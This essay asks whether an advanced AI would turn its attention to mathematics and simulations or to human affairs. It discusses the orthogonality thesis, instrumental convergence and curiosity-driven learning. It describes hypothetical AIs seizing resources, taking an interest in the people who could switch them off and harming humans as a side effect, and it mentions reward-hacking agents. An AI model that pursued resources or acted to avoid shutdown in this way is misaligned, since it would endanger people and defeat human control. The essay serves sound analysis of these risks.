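# Where an Advanced AI's Attention Would Be Directed: Mathematics and Simulated Worlds or Human Affairs

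## What does it mean to ask where an AI's attention would go?

People who speculate about very advanced AI often ask what it would spend its time on. One common answer is that it would turn away from human affairs to mathematics, simulations of its own making or exchanges with other machines. Some who expect this find it reassuring, because a machine with no interest in people would have no reason to come into conflict with them. Others, many of them researchers who study how advanced AI could cause harm, reply that a machine can do great damage to things it never thinks about. Most of the dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task, though some of the evidence comes from systems already in use.

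### Thinking, wanting and affecting

Suppose a number theorist at a university thinks about prime numbers all day. She wants a proof, but she may also want a permanent post or the good opinion of a few colleagues. Her work also has effects that she neither thinks about nor wants. The university burns fuel to heat and light her office, and the smoke drifts over people she has never thought about. Someone who knew only that she thinks about primes could not work out what she wants or whose air her work pollutes.

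An AI, too, may think mostly about things other than what it ultimately wants. Its attention to a subject is the share of its thinking and action that goes to that subject. Its final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help with something else. A standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Most of its thinking would go to metallurgy, energy supply, factory design and the people who might switch it off, rather than to paperclips themselves. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about science in *Orthogonality Thesis*. A paperclip maximizer doesn't need to love knowledge to study electromagnetism, because it can see as well as anyone that the knowledge will help it make more paperclips later.

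Indifference means giving a thing no weight, for or against, in one's final goals. An AI could be indifferent to people and still study them closely, just as a chess player thinks hard about the opponent's bishop without wishing it well or ill.

Abstract domains and simulated worlds are often suggested as places where an AI's attention might settle. An abstract domain is a subject, such as number theory, whose facts do not depend on the physical world. For example, 17 would still be prime if every computer stopped. A simulated world is an environment that exists only as a computation running on physical hardware, so everything in it vanishes when the power fails. An AI needs hardware and electricity to think about either one.

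### The argument from interest to safety

The blog essay World of Weird Things' *when machines won’t need us anymore* (2025) is a good specimen of the popular case. Its author imagines a self-aware superintelligence to which humans matter about as much as ants matter to humans. The machine finds human rules arbitrary and human leaders ridiculous, tires of the questions people put to it, and decides to "retreat into a virtual universe of its own making". The author thinks this may be the likeliest result of building an intelligence far beyond the human kind. Without the science fiction, the reasoning runs as follows:

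1. An advanced AI would be more interested in abstract things than in humans.
2. So it would be indifferent to humans.
3. So it would leave humans alone.

Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, an advanced AI might not prefer abstract things. It might find people, weather, or beetles more absorbing than algebra, or have no interests beyond the work its makers gave it.

An AI that prefers mathematics would not necessarily be indifferent to humans. A novelist absorbed in a book may go a whole day without thinking of her children, but she would leave her desk at once if their school called. Similarly, an AI could spend nearly all its thinking on topology while keeping human welfare among its final goals and occasionally checking on it.

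Suppose instead that the AI really is indifferent to people, with no motive either to hurt them for its own sake or to avoid hurting them. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This strong claim depends on how much of the world the AI uses and what it would lose by sparing the rest, but the popular argument needs an answer to it. People are safe from an indifferent AI only if it has no use for anything they depend on or has some reason of its own to leave those things in place. The World of Weird Things essay mentions that the machine might need resources but simply assumes that it would not fight humans for them.

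### Can any intelligence have any goal?

The best-known thesis about intelligence and goals is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures the two as perpendicular axes of a graph, with possible minds at nearly any point. The thesis conflicts with the popular argument, which begins from the idea that enough intelligence brings a taste for the abstract.

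Bostrom's argument rests on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An intelligent agent searches through possible plans for one that serves its goal well, and this kind of search can serve any goal. So nothing in the skill itself rules out a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

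Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion by imagining that aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would remember to eat, invest in better factories, and do whatever research helped. A capable mind can therefore work out which plan yields the most paperclips, and an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake needs no further ability to do so. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, which says that such an agent is possible somewhere among all possible designs, from a strong form, which says that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything in order to keep its goal.

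The thesis has exceptions. Bostrom allows that a very simple mind might lack the memory for complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis but first grants that it is false if taken literally. In one of its counterexamples, from mathematics, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement (roughly, a true statement that a given reasoner cannot prove) of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. That statement changes every time the agent improves. Cases like this are contrived and don't refute the general claim.

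Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an AI could have. It doesn't predict which goals a real AI is likely to have, and he adds in a note that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing may be hard in practice. In the version given in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, whether human welfare, the moral good or a dislike of power. The same is true of a love of mathematics. An AI could have one, but anyone who predicts this has to explain where it would come from, and high intelligence alone doesn't explain it. The prediction that a machine would grow bored with people has a similar gap, because boredom is a human trait and Bostrom warns that an artificial mind need not share any human motives.

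### Would a very intelligent mind see what is worth wanting?

Many people find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. They think a mind that understood everything would understand that some things are worth wanting and that paperclips are not. Someone who thinks mathematical truth is one of the things most worth wanting could argue in the same way that an advanced AI would turn to mathematics.

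The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon develop the objection by arguing that humans can ask whether their goals make sense, so a machine that is better than humans at every kind of thinking should be able to ask this too. They argue that people who make the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival use "intelligence" to mean a general ability when they predict that machines will surpass people, but only skill at reaching goals when they say that such machines could want anything. Häggström (2021) defends the usual case against them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to features that matter for knowledge may depend on each other, so that a system could hardly acquire one without the other.

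Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers that these arguments concern abilities, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns motives. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to act on them. It might be able to reconsider its goals but see no point in doing so. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees the murders and opposes them now. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to start loving humanity, because that would mean fewer paperclips.

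Humans seem to revise their deepest goals, which looks like a counterexample. Dung replies that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection does not revise. Dung also suggests that people and machines may differ here, because training can fix a machine's goals by a process separate from its reasoning.

A stronger version of the objection relies on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a good enough mind can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right feels some pull towards doing it (moral internalism). Then a superintelligence would know what is right and would be moved to do it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths and 41 per cent towards internalism,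 although Dung notes that philosophers who believe in objective moral truths are less likely to be internalists.

Dung replies that internalism is a view about when to call something a moral judgement, not a prediction of how a machine will behave. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist need not call this impossible. The internalist would say that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but that would not protect anyone. Some people would not call any mind with foolish goals "intelligent". Yudkowsky similarly replies that a machine that can build structures around stars has the same power whatever people call it.

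This reply is convincing about what is possible, but it is a weaker guide to the machines people will actually build. Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a reward its designers specify. Such systems learn to pursue almost any reward, including badly chosen ones. Some game-playing programs, for example, move in circles forever because circling scores points. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills from just any reward, or whether broad competence narrows the goals it can end up with. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that a clean split between intelligence and values is unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be right about animals, but it does not tell us which values a trained machine would have.

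Even if the objection succeeded, it would do little to support the claim that an advanced AI would leave people alone. Oxford University Press's blog essay *What might superintelligences value?* grants, for the sake of argument, the view it associates with Immanuel Kant, that knowledge changes the desires of rational beings until they agree. But the essay suggests that this agreement might not favour humans. Superintelligences seeking a deeper understanding of the universe might discover some purpose in it to which humans are irrelevant, and even machines designed to be friendly might then disregard people.

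### An AI that wants only number theory

An imaginary AI whose only final goal is to settle open questions in number theory makes the rest of the discussion easier to follow. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a well-known earlier version, an AI whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Bostrom's AI converts the solar system into material for computing. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026, without using resources on that scale. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

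Mathematics still has plenty of open questions. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. No search can confirm it, because any search finds only finitely many pairs. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and others soon cut the figure to 246. In September 2026 Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI, used an AI model to lower it to 186, but he told Han (2026), in *Twin Prime Gap Record Falls to 186*, that a proof of the conjecture was still far away.

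For this AI, a question is settled once a correct proof or disproof exists, whether or not any person understands it. A proof can exist before people understand it. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis, welcomed Alpöge's proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) and anticipated an "arduous" journey towards human understanding of it.

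The goal does not mention people, so the AI is indifferent to them by design. It is less clear where its attention would go. If more computing power would settle more questions, the AI has a reason to think about chips, power stations and their owners. Bostrom's companion thesis of instrumental convergence suggests that it would do so. The thesis holds that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

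## Who has expected advanced minds to turn away from human affairs, and why?

If Bostrom is right, even a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems would think a good deal about power stations and the people who own them. Several scientists, futurists and novelists have instead expected a sufficiently advanced mind to outgrow human affairs and spend its time elsewhere. Most of them wrote before anyone could watch a capable AI system choose its own subject, so they argue from analogy and from physics. Only some of them conclude that people would be safe.

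### The company of other machines

The best-known prediction comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose research group developed long short-term memory, a kind of neural network. Since 1990 he has worked on artificial curiosity, which means rewarding a program for learning something new. In a 2015 Reddit AMA, he predicted that very smart AIs "will be mostly interested in other supersmart AIs, not in humans" (FastML, *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*).

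In an interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most beings are interested in those similar to themselves because they share goals and can therefore help or compete with each other. Politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. Superintelligent AIs would likewise be interested in one another, and people would interest them about as much as ants interest us.

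Schmidhuber uses the same principle to argue that people need not be afraid. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says the ones to fear are those who share your goals and have to fight you for them, which is why a man's worst enemy is another man. Machines with different goals would have little reason to fight us.

People think mostly about people, but creatures also pay attention to what they use and what gets in their way. A dairy farmer thinks about cows all day without sharing their goals, and a virologist may spend forty years on influenza. Schmidhuber's principle would also keep AIs interested in people for quite a while, because an AI has good reason to treat people as partners or rivals as long as they own the data centres, supply the electricity and can switch the machines off. The principle predicts that an AI will lose interest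 only once people can neither help nor threaten it.

The argument also requires many AIs, since a single superintelligence would have no company of its own kind. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, Schmidhuber predicts a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals and calls the lone all-powerful AI of many science fiction novels unrealistic. That may be right, but it is a forecast about AI development, and it could be wrong even if he is right that animals such as frogs are most interested in their own kind.

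Tracy Atkins, a science fiction author, bases a similar expectation on the gap in ability alone. In *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You*, Atkins (2012) complains that people discuss only friendly and hostile AI and forget a third kind that takes no interest in humanity. Atkins suggests that even an AI that began as friendly or hostile might lose interest in us as its intelligence pulled further ahead of ours. But greater ability can also make simple creatures more interesting, because there is more that one can find out about them. People began to study bacteria only once they were able to build microscopes, and thousands of biologists have since spent their careers on them.

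### Curious about people first, bored with them later

Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs will be "super interested in us and their origins" for as long as they don't understand life and civilization, but that in the long run they will be much more interested in their own kind. The interview's headline seems to contradict this forecast because it has him saying only that AIs will be very interested in us. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that once the machines understand life, they will lose interest in it, as anybody does with things they understand. This follows from his theory of curiosity, in which a subject is interesting only while there is something left to learn from it.

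He also expects AIs to differ in how much life and humanity interest them. In the 2017 essay, he writes that some will remain fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it, while most will turn to the opportunities in space. In the 2024 talk *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that AI scientists will be very interested in how they emerged from human civilization, but that only specialist "AI historians" will want all the details. Humanity would be to them roughly what the Bronze Age is to us, a subject that mildly interests most people and that a few study professionally.

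The two claims are consistent, then, but they give different reasons not to worry. On the Lex Fridman podcast, Schmidhuber spoke of "some sort of protection through lack of interest". Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) summarizes him as arguing that AI scientists will want to protect life because they will find their origins fascinating. Fascination and lack of interest can't protect people at the same time. If fascination protects people at first, that protection ends once the machines have learned what they wanted to know, and people's safety then depends on the machines having moved elsewhere.

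In If Anyone Builds It's *Taking the AI's Perspective*, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the claim that an AI's curiosity would protect humans. They consider an AI whose one overriding goal is to find simple explanations for what it observes, which Schmidhuber has proposed as a goal for superintelligence. Humans supply such an AI with science and art to explain, but it could do far better by building devices that repeatedly expand a short code into complicated data and then reveal the code, with no humans involved. The objection works against an AI with that single goal, but it is weaker against the mixed population of AIs that Schmidhuber expects, some of which might be curious about people in particular. He does not say how many of those there would be or how much power they would have.

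### More room in space

Schmidhuber thinks that the machines would ignore people and mostly live away from Earth. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, and the asteroid belt holds plenty of material for robots that build more robots. Space is hostile to human bodies but suitable for machines designed for it. He therefore expects AIs to spread through the solar system and then, within a few hundred thousand years, through the galaxy, sending themselves by radio from transmitter to receiver. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports that he told a conference that year that AI civilization would set its own goals and expand "in a way where humans cannot follow".

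Because this argument is about resources, even an AI that found people interesting would have reason to go where the energy is. The argument also implies that the machines' physical needs would be very large. In the podcast he says that computing and building robots take matter and energy, and that he finds it inconceivable that AI civilization would not expand. The claim that this expansion would bypass Earth needs a separate defence.

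His older remarks make that harder to take for granted. In the online interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he quotes his own claim, from a paper, that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". Once someone publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, he argues, many users will give their AIs goals that partly conflict with human ones. Physical laws and the availability of resources will then determine which goals spread, and the survivors will decide afterwards which values were good. Asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, he answered, "Low for the next few months." When a Reddit reader asked him about the "doomed" passage in 2015, he replied that the biggest threat to humans would, as always, come from other humans, because they have similar goals. By that reasoning, AIs competing for resources could also be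 a threat, since they would share at least one goal with humans.

### Questions without end

The physicist Freeman Dyson had a different reason for expecting a great mind to devote itself to knowledge. The science writer John Horgan, who interviewed him in 1993, describes his view in the Scientific American article *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*. In a 1979 paper, Dyson argued that intelligence could survive almost forever in an expanding universe if it used energy sparingly. In a 1988 book, he imagined mind spreading until it "informs and controls the universe", and asked what it would then choose to do. Olaf Stapledon, the novelist who inspired Dyson, had supposed that a cosmic mind would be an artist who created whole universes. Dyson guessed it would be a scientist, and he was confident it would never finish its work.

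Part of his confidence came from Kurt Gödel. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements about numbers undecided, meaning that nobody can prove or disprove them from those axioms. A mathematician can add an undecided statement as a new axiom, but the larger system will have undecided statements of its own, so mathematics can go on forever.

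Dyson extended this to physics. He told Horgan that since the laws of physics are mathematical, it was "sort of plausible" that physics would be open-ended too. Horgan quotes him calling mathematics "inconsistent", but that is a slip, because Gödel's theorem concerns incompleteness. The step to physics is also loose, because physicists might one day write down all the basic laws and still be unable to work out everything that follows from them. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, but no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Whether or not physicists find all the basic laws, a mind that wanted knowledge would not run short of questions.

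Dyson's argument is a good reply to people who think that a superintelligence would solve everything and then sit idle, but it is much weaker as a prediction of what a superintelligence would care about. It assumes a taste for knowledge and shows that the taste could last. The supply of stamps one could print and collect is also endless, but that is no reason to expect a superintelligence to collect them. The argument also does not favour mathematics over people, since people keep doing new things and historians do not run out of questions. Horgan finds it hard to imagine a godlike computer fussing over maths or physics puzzles. He guesses that it would ponder the riddle of its own origin, and for a machine that people built, that riddle would lead back to human affairs. He calls this whole kind of speculation "scientific theology".

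### Worlds smaller than ours

The futurist John Smart expects advanced minds to go in the opposite direction from Schmidhuber's robots. He calls his idea the transcension hypothesis. An early version appeared in 2002, and in Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, he recalls first presenting it to an academic audience at a Royal Society conference in 2010. The main statement is his 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis*. It is an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere if the universe should contain a lot of it. The argument goes roughly like this:

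1. Living things change in two ways. Evolution is largely unpredictable, while development follows a set course, so that identical twins pass through the same stages of growth.
2. The universe as a whole is like this too. Most of what happens in it is unpredictable, but a few processes lead to the same result everywhere, as when two stars of the same type age in the same way.
3. One of the predictable processes is that advancing civilizations do more and more with less space, time, energy and matter. Computer chips are a familiar example.
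4. Continued far enough, this takes a civilization into "inner space", where its computing becomes ever smaller and denser until it reaches something like a black hole. Smart thinks that such places may be ideal for computing and learning.
5. So every sufficiently advanced civilization leaves the universe that we can observe, and we see nobody.

In Smart's account, inner space is attractive because a dense enough computer could run simulations so rich that travelling between the stars would add little. This is the most developed version of the idea that an advanced mind would retreat into worlds of its own. Smart's minds would still be physical, packing matter and energy together as tightly as physics allows.

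The weakest step in Smart's argument is from the claim that advancing civilizations tend to do this to the claim that all of them do. He needs the stronger claim because a rule with exceptions wouldn't explain why we see no other civilizations. He defends it by comparing civilizations that resist transcension to "developmental failures", in a passage reproduced in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), and says such failures are very rare late in the life of any developing organism. But embryos develop reliably because natural selection has eliminated the ones that didn't over hundreds of millions of years. Civilizations on different planets have no common ancestor and no such history. Smart speculates that universes might reproduce through black holes, which would allow selection among them, but nobody has observed this.

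Eugen Leitl had already raised the problem in 2002, after the writer Giulio Prisco summarized the early version of the hypothesis on a mailing list (Prisco 2002, in *Practical Cosmology*). In Prisco's summary, a civilization soon learns to leave space-time for a more attractive environment. Leitl replied that a single culture that failed to leave would spread until others could detect it from very far away. The hypothesis therefore requires either that leaving is extremely easy or that those who leave somehow wipe out the slower civilizations around them. It also relies on what he called "magic physics". Leitl thought it simpler to assume that intelligent life is very rare.

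A defender could weaken the claim to say that many, but not all, advanced minds turn inward. That would still be an interesting forecast about AI, but it would not explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations, which was the main observation Smart had to explain. The case for inner space would then rest on extending a trend in miniaturization enormously far.

Schmidhuber draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same silence. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that as a boy he wondered whether the great empty regions between clusters of galaxies were places where AI civilizations were already using the light of every star. Then he learned that gravity alone explains these regions. He next considered dark matter as a possible sign of such civilizations, but gave that up because it left no good reason why so many stars in our own galaxy are still visible. He now thinks it plausible that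 we are the first, at least within a few hundred million light years. Both men think advanced minds would not stay absorbed in life on Earth, but they disagree about whether those minds would fill the galaxy or vanish from it.

The physicist Frank Wilczek, according to the interstellar-flight website Centauri Dreams, thinks that the most advanced quantum computing works best where it is cold and dark, and that a civilization based on it might want to be left alone. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, argues that a mind with perfect memory and unlimited powers of thought would have no use for technology. Both ideas could explain why we see no sign of advanced minds in the sky, but we would also see none if no such minds existed.

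### Machines in novels

Some of these ideas appeared first in novels, as the writers above often acknowledge. Prisco credits Greg Egan with outlining transcension in *Diaspora*, and Atkins cites William Gibson's *Neuromancer* for an AI that wants to leave home.

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) is the closest thing to a classic on the subject. In it, the American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to plan its wars. The fourteenth loses interest in strategy, which it finds trivial beside questions about the nature of existence, and tells the generals that the best way to secure peace is to disarm. It then lectures to scientists before falling silent. A still more advanced machine, Honest Annie, won't talk to people at all. Golem has lost interest in what people want from it, but it still devotes its first lecture to humankind and its place in evolution.

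Iain M. Banks imagined a happier arrangement in his novels about the Culture, an interstellar society. Machines called Minds run its ships and artificial habitats, where billions of people live in comfort. In *Excession* (1996), the Minds use their spare capacity to invent universes with different laws of nature and explore their mathematics, which they enjoy more than anything in the ordinary universe. But they still look after people, which takes only a small part of their attention. They also remember that their hardware is in the ordinary universe, where something could switch it off.

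This fiction is not evidence about real machines, because Lem and Banks gave their machines whatever interests suited the story. Lem also imagined advanced minds in more than one way. Horgan notes in Scientific American that the sentient planet in Lem's *Solaris* (1961) is a mind that people cannot understand at all. The novels can still show which combinations of interests make sense, such as the Minds' passion for mathematics alongside their care for people.

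### Who thinks people would be safe?

Dyson does not say that people would be safe, only that we may grow along with the cosmic mind or "we may be left behind". Smart's hypothesis is about what happens to whole civilizations, and does not imply that anyone who stays outside would be safe while a civilization turns its surroundings into a denser computer. Lem's Golem makes people no promises. Banks's people are safe because the Minds are fond of them, not because of how the Minds spend their spare time.

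Atkins treats lack of interest as roughly harmless. The uninterested AI in the essay might wall itself off from us or leave, and the loss Atkins mentions is that all the money and research would have been wasted.

Schmidhuber goes furthest. After describing how AIs could colonize the Milky Way, he told Deutsche Telekom, "that's why I'm not worried at all", and added that nobody else had reason to worry either. He was more careful on Reddit in 2015, saying there is probably no lasting way to control systems much smarter than humans and that "we may hope" for few conflicts of goals. In the interview with The Hindu he denied that AIs would exterminate us the way people suppose the Neanderthals were exterminated, pointing out that there are still lots of frogs. In the same answer he conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some we never knew existed.

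## What would make a machine interested in one thing rather than another?

Schmidhuber's frogs and Dyson's cosmic scientist come from guesses about what an advanced mind would enjoy. A learning program needs something more exact, because it can seek out interesting things only if it can calculate how interesting they are. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, none of which contains a term for mathematics, simulations or people. A machine's interests would therefore depend on what it already knows, what it can work out and, in some cases, its other goals.

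### Information that serves another goal

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to choose after learning something than before. The standard formula takes the expected value of the best choice after observing and subtracts the value of the best choice now:

VOI = Eₓ[maxₐ E(U | a, x)] − maxₐ E(U | a)

Here U measures how well things turn out by the agent's own goals, a is an action, and x is a result the agent might observe.

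The imaginary AI that wants only to settle open questions in number theory can run a long computation at a large data centre, which would settle 10 questions, or at a small one, which would settle 6. The company that supplies power to the large one may be about to cut it off, and then a computation there would settle nothing. If the AI thinks the chance of this is one in two, the large data centre would settle 5 questions on average, so it picks the small one, which settles 6. If it can find out the company's plans first, then half the time it learns that the power will stay on and settles 10 questions, and the other half it uses the small data centre and settles 6. The average is 8, so knowing the company's plans is worth 2 questions to it.

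If the chance of a power cut were one in a hundred, the same information would be worth only 0.06 of a question, and it would be worth nothing if the AI had its own power supply. On this account, an AI's interest in people depends on how much they can still affect its plans and how hard they are to predict.

A paperclip maximizer would likewise learn only the mathematics that serves its goal, such as the geometry of packing paperclips. It might build simulated worlds to test its factories or predict what the electricity company will do, but it would stop running them once they no longer changed its decisions. Value of information therefore can't explain why an AI would pursue mathematics or simulations for their own sake.

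### Rewarding surprise

Intrinsic curiosity is a reward or goal for learning itself, whether or not the knowledge is useful. The simplest way to give a machine something like it is to have the machine predict what it will see after each action, and to give it a larger reward the further the prediction is from what happens. In a common version, the reward is 1 bit for an event to which the machine gave a probability of one half, and about 10 bits for an event to which it gave a probability of one in a thousand.

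Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the game score, but one version still outscored a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and another discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange games so that a curious player will keep making progress.

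The same reward fails when something can never be predicted. The standard example is the noisy TV, a television that shows something random whenever the agent changes the channel. Burda and colleagues put one in a maze where the agent also earned a reward for reaching a goal. The television drastically slowed learning, although with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

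An advanced AI with this kind of curiosity would attend to whatever it predicted worst. That might be people, since they are hard to predict, but it might equally be dice or a screen of static. In mathematics, the digits of pi would hold its attention only if it lacked a formula for them.

An obvious fix is to reward the machine for improving its predictions, so that static soon stops earning a reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) does this by training a second network to estimate the predictor's past error, then rewarding the difference between that estimate and the present error. In one test, agents drove a simulated car and could also choose an action that showed them random observations. With that action available, the paper's agent explored 12 per cent fewer of the possible states, while the six rival methods explored between 33 and 86 per cent fewer. Four of the rivals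 had explored more than the paper's agent when there was no noise, so the method's advantage is in resisting distraction. Improvement is also hard to measure. *Curiosity V2*, a 1991 version of the idea, rewards the improvement from a single training step, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that this figure can be large by chance even where there is nothing to learn.

### Rewarding information about the world

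Information gain measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs. The agent starts with probabilities for a set of hypotheses and revises them after the observation. The gain is how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be expressed in bits.

Suppose an agent has two coins. It knows the first is fair, and the second is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. A toss of the first coin is as unpredictable as a toss can be, at 1 bit, but the agent learns nothing about the coin from it. A toss of the second is more predictable, because the chance of heads is three in four, but on average it gives the agent 0.31 bits of information about whether the coin is fair. An agent that seeks surprise will keep tossing the first coin, while one that seeks information will toss the second until it is sure,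 then stop.

The AI researcher Laurent Orseau made the first kind of mistake in his own design. His *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* defined an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world optimally, without a teacher or any other reward. The agent works in a world without chance, but in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he admitted that it might mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced it with an agent that maximizes information gain. The paper proved that this agent does not treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never escape, and learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take. *Hooked on Noise*, an online demonstration, puts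 both kinds of agent on a grid with one flickering tile. The older kind gets stuck there, while the newer one ignores the tile and explores the rest of the grid.

Orseau told MIRI that knowledge differs from reward because an agent cannot fake it. An agent that tampers with its surroundings to produce new observations already knows what it put there, so it learns nothing. An agent that seeks knowledge would therefore gain little from a delusion box, which lets it set its own observations. This is a reason to doubt that such a machine would write a pleasant simulated world for itself and stay there. It could still learn from a simulation whose outcome it couldn't foresee.

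An information-seeking AI would study people, since it would have a great deal to learn about eight billion of them, but it would have no reason to prefer them to other subjects. The exact position of a grain of sand also takes many bits to describe, and those bits would count as much as any fact about a person's life. The AI might go wherever it could learn most quickly, which could be a beach rather than a city.

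### Why a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from a theorem

The agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter describe is an idealization that no real computer could run, and it would have no curiosity about mathematics at all. The reason is a basic rule of probability. A perfectly consistent reasoner gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it accepts. So if T is a theorem, P(T) = 1, and for any hypothesis H,

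P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H).

Learning T changes none of the agent's beliefs, so the information gain is zero. The value of information is also zero, because none of the agent's choices would change.

If a perfect reasoner had heard about Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it would have learned nothing about prime numbers, only that people and machines had by then managed to find a proof. A perfect reasoner looking for information would therefore learn more from studying mathematicians than from studying mathematics. It still would not know whether the statements Dyson relied on, which its axioms leave undecided, are true, but more reasoning from those axioms would not settle them.

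Real minds can be curious about mathematics because they have not worked out everything that follows from what they know. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The rules of multiplication were enough to work this out, but finding the factors took Cole a great deal of labour. A superintelligence would find that calculation trivial but would still face others that were too long for it. Greater ability would therefore change which theorems were informative to a machine, but some informative theorems would remain. A formal account of mathematical curiosity needs to include the time and effort that thinking takes, which ordinary information gain leaves out.

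### Saving bits

Schmidhuber's own theory is about reasoners with limited computing power. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), an agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter way to write it down. When it finds one, its reward is the number of bits the new method saves on that same history.

For example, a machine might have recorded 700 high tides at 20 bits each, or 14,000 bits. It then discovers a rule for how the moon and sun drive the tides. The rule takes 1,000 bits to write down and leaves small errors that take 5 bits per tide, so the whole record now takes 4,500 bits and the machine earns a reward of 9,500. The following year it earns nothing from the rule, because it has already learned it. Schmidhuber points out that a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally dull on this theory, because a record of the dark room is already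 as short as it can be and a record of the noise can't be shortened. He thinks the same drive explains the work of painters, comedians and pure mathematicians.

It is less clear that a machine rewarded for compressing its data would gain much from mathematics. Suppose it has a table showing, for each of the 78,497 odd primes below a million, whether the prime is the sum of two square numbers. Fermat found that this is true exactly when the prime leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. His rule can replace the 78,497-bit table, but so can a very short program that tries every pair of squares, so the rule mostly saves computing time.

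Schmidhuber has a measure that counts each halving of running time as one bit. A theorem that makes a calculation a thousand times faster is therefore worth about 10 bits, and one that makes it a million times faster is worth about 20, compared with 9,500 for the tides. Mathematics can be worth much more when it helps to describe observations, as it does in physics, but number theory for its own sake seems to offer little reward to a machine that counts bits. A machine that had never thought of the short program would be impressed by Fermat's rule, but only until it thought of the program.

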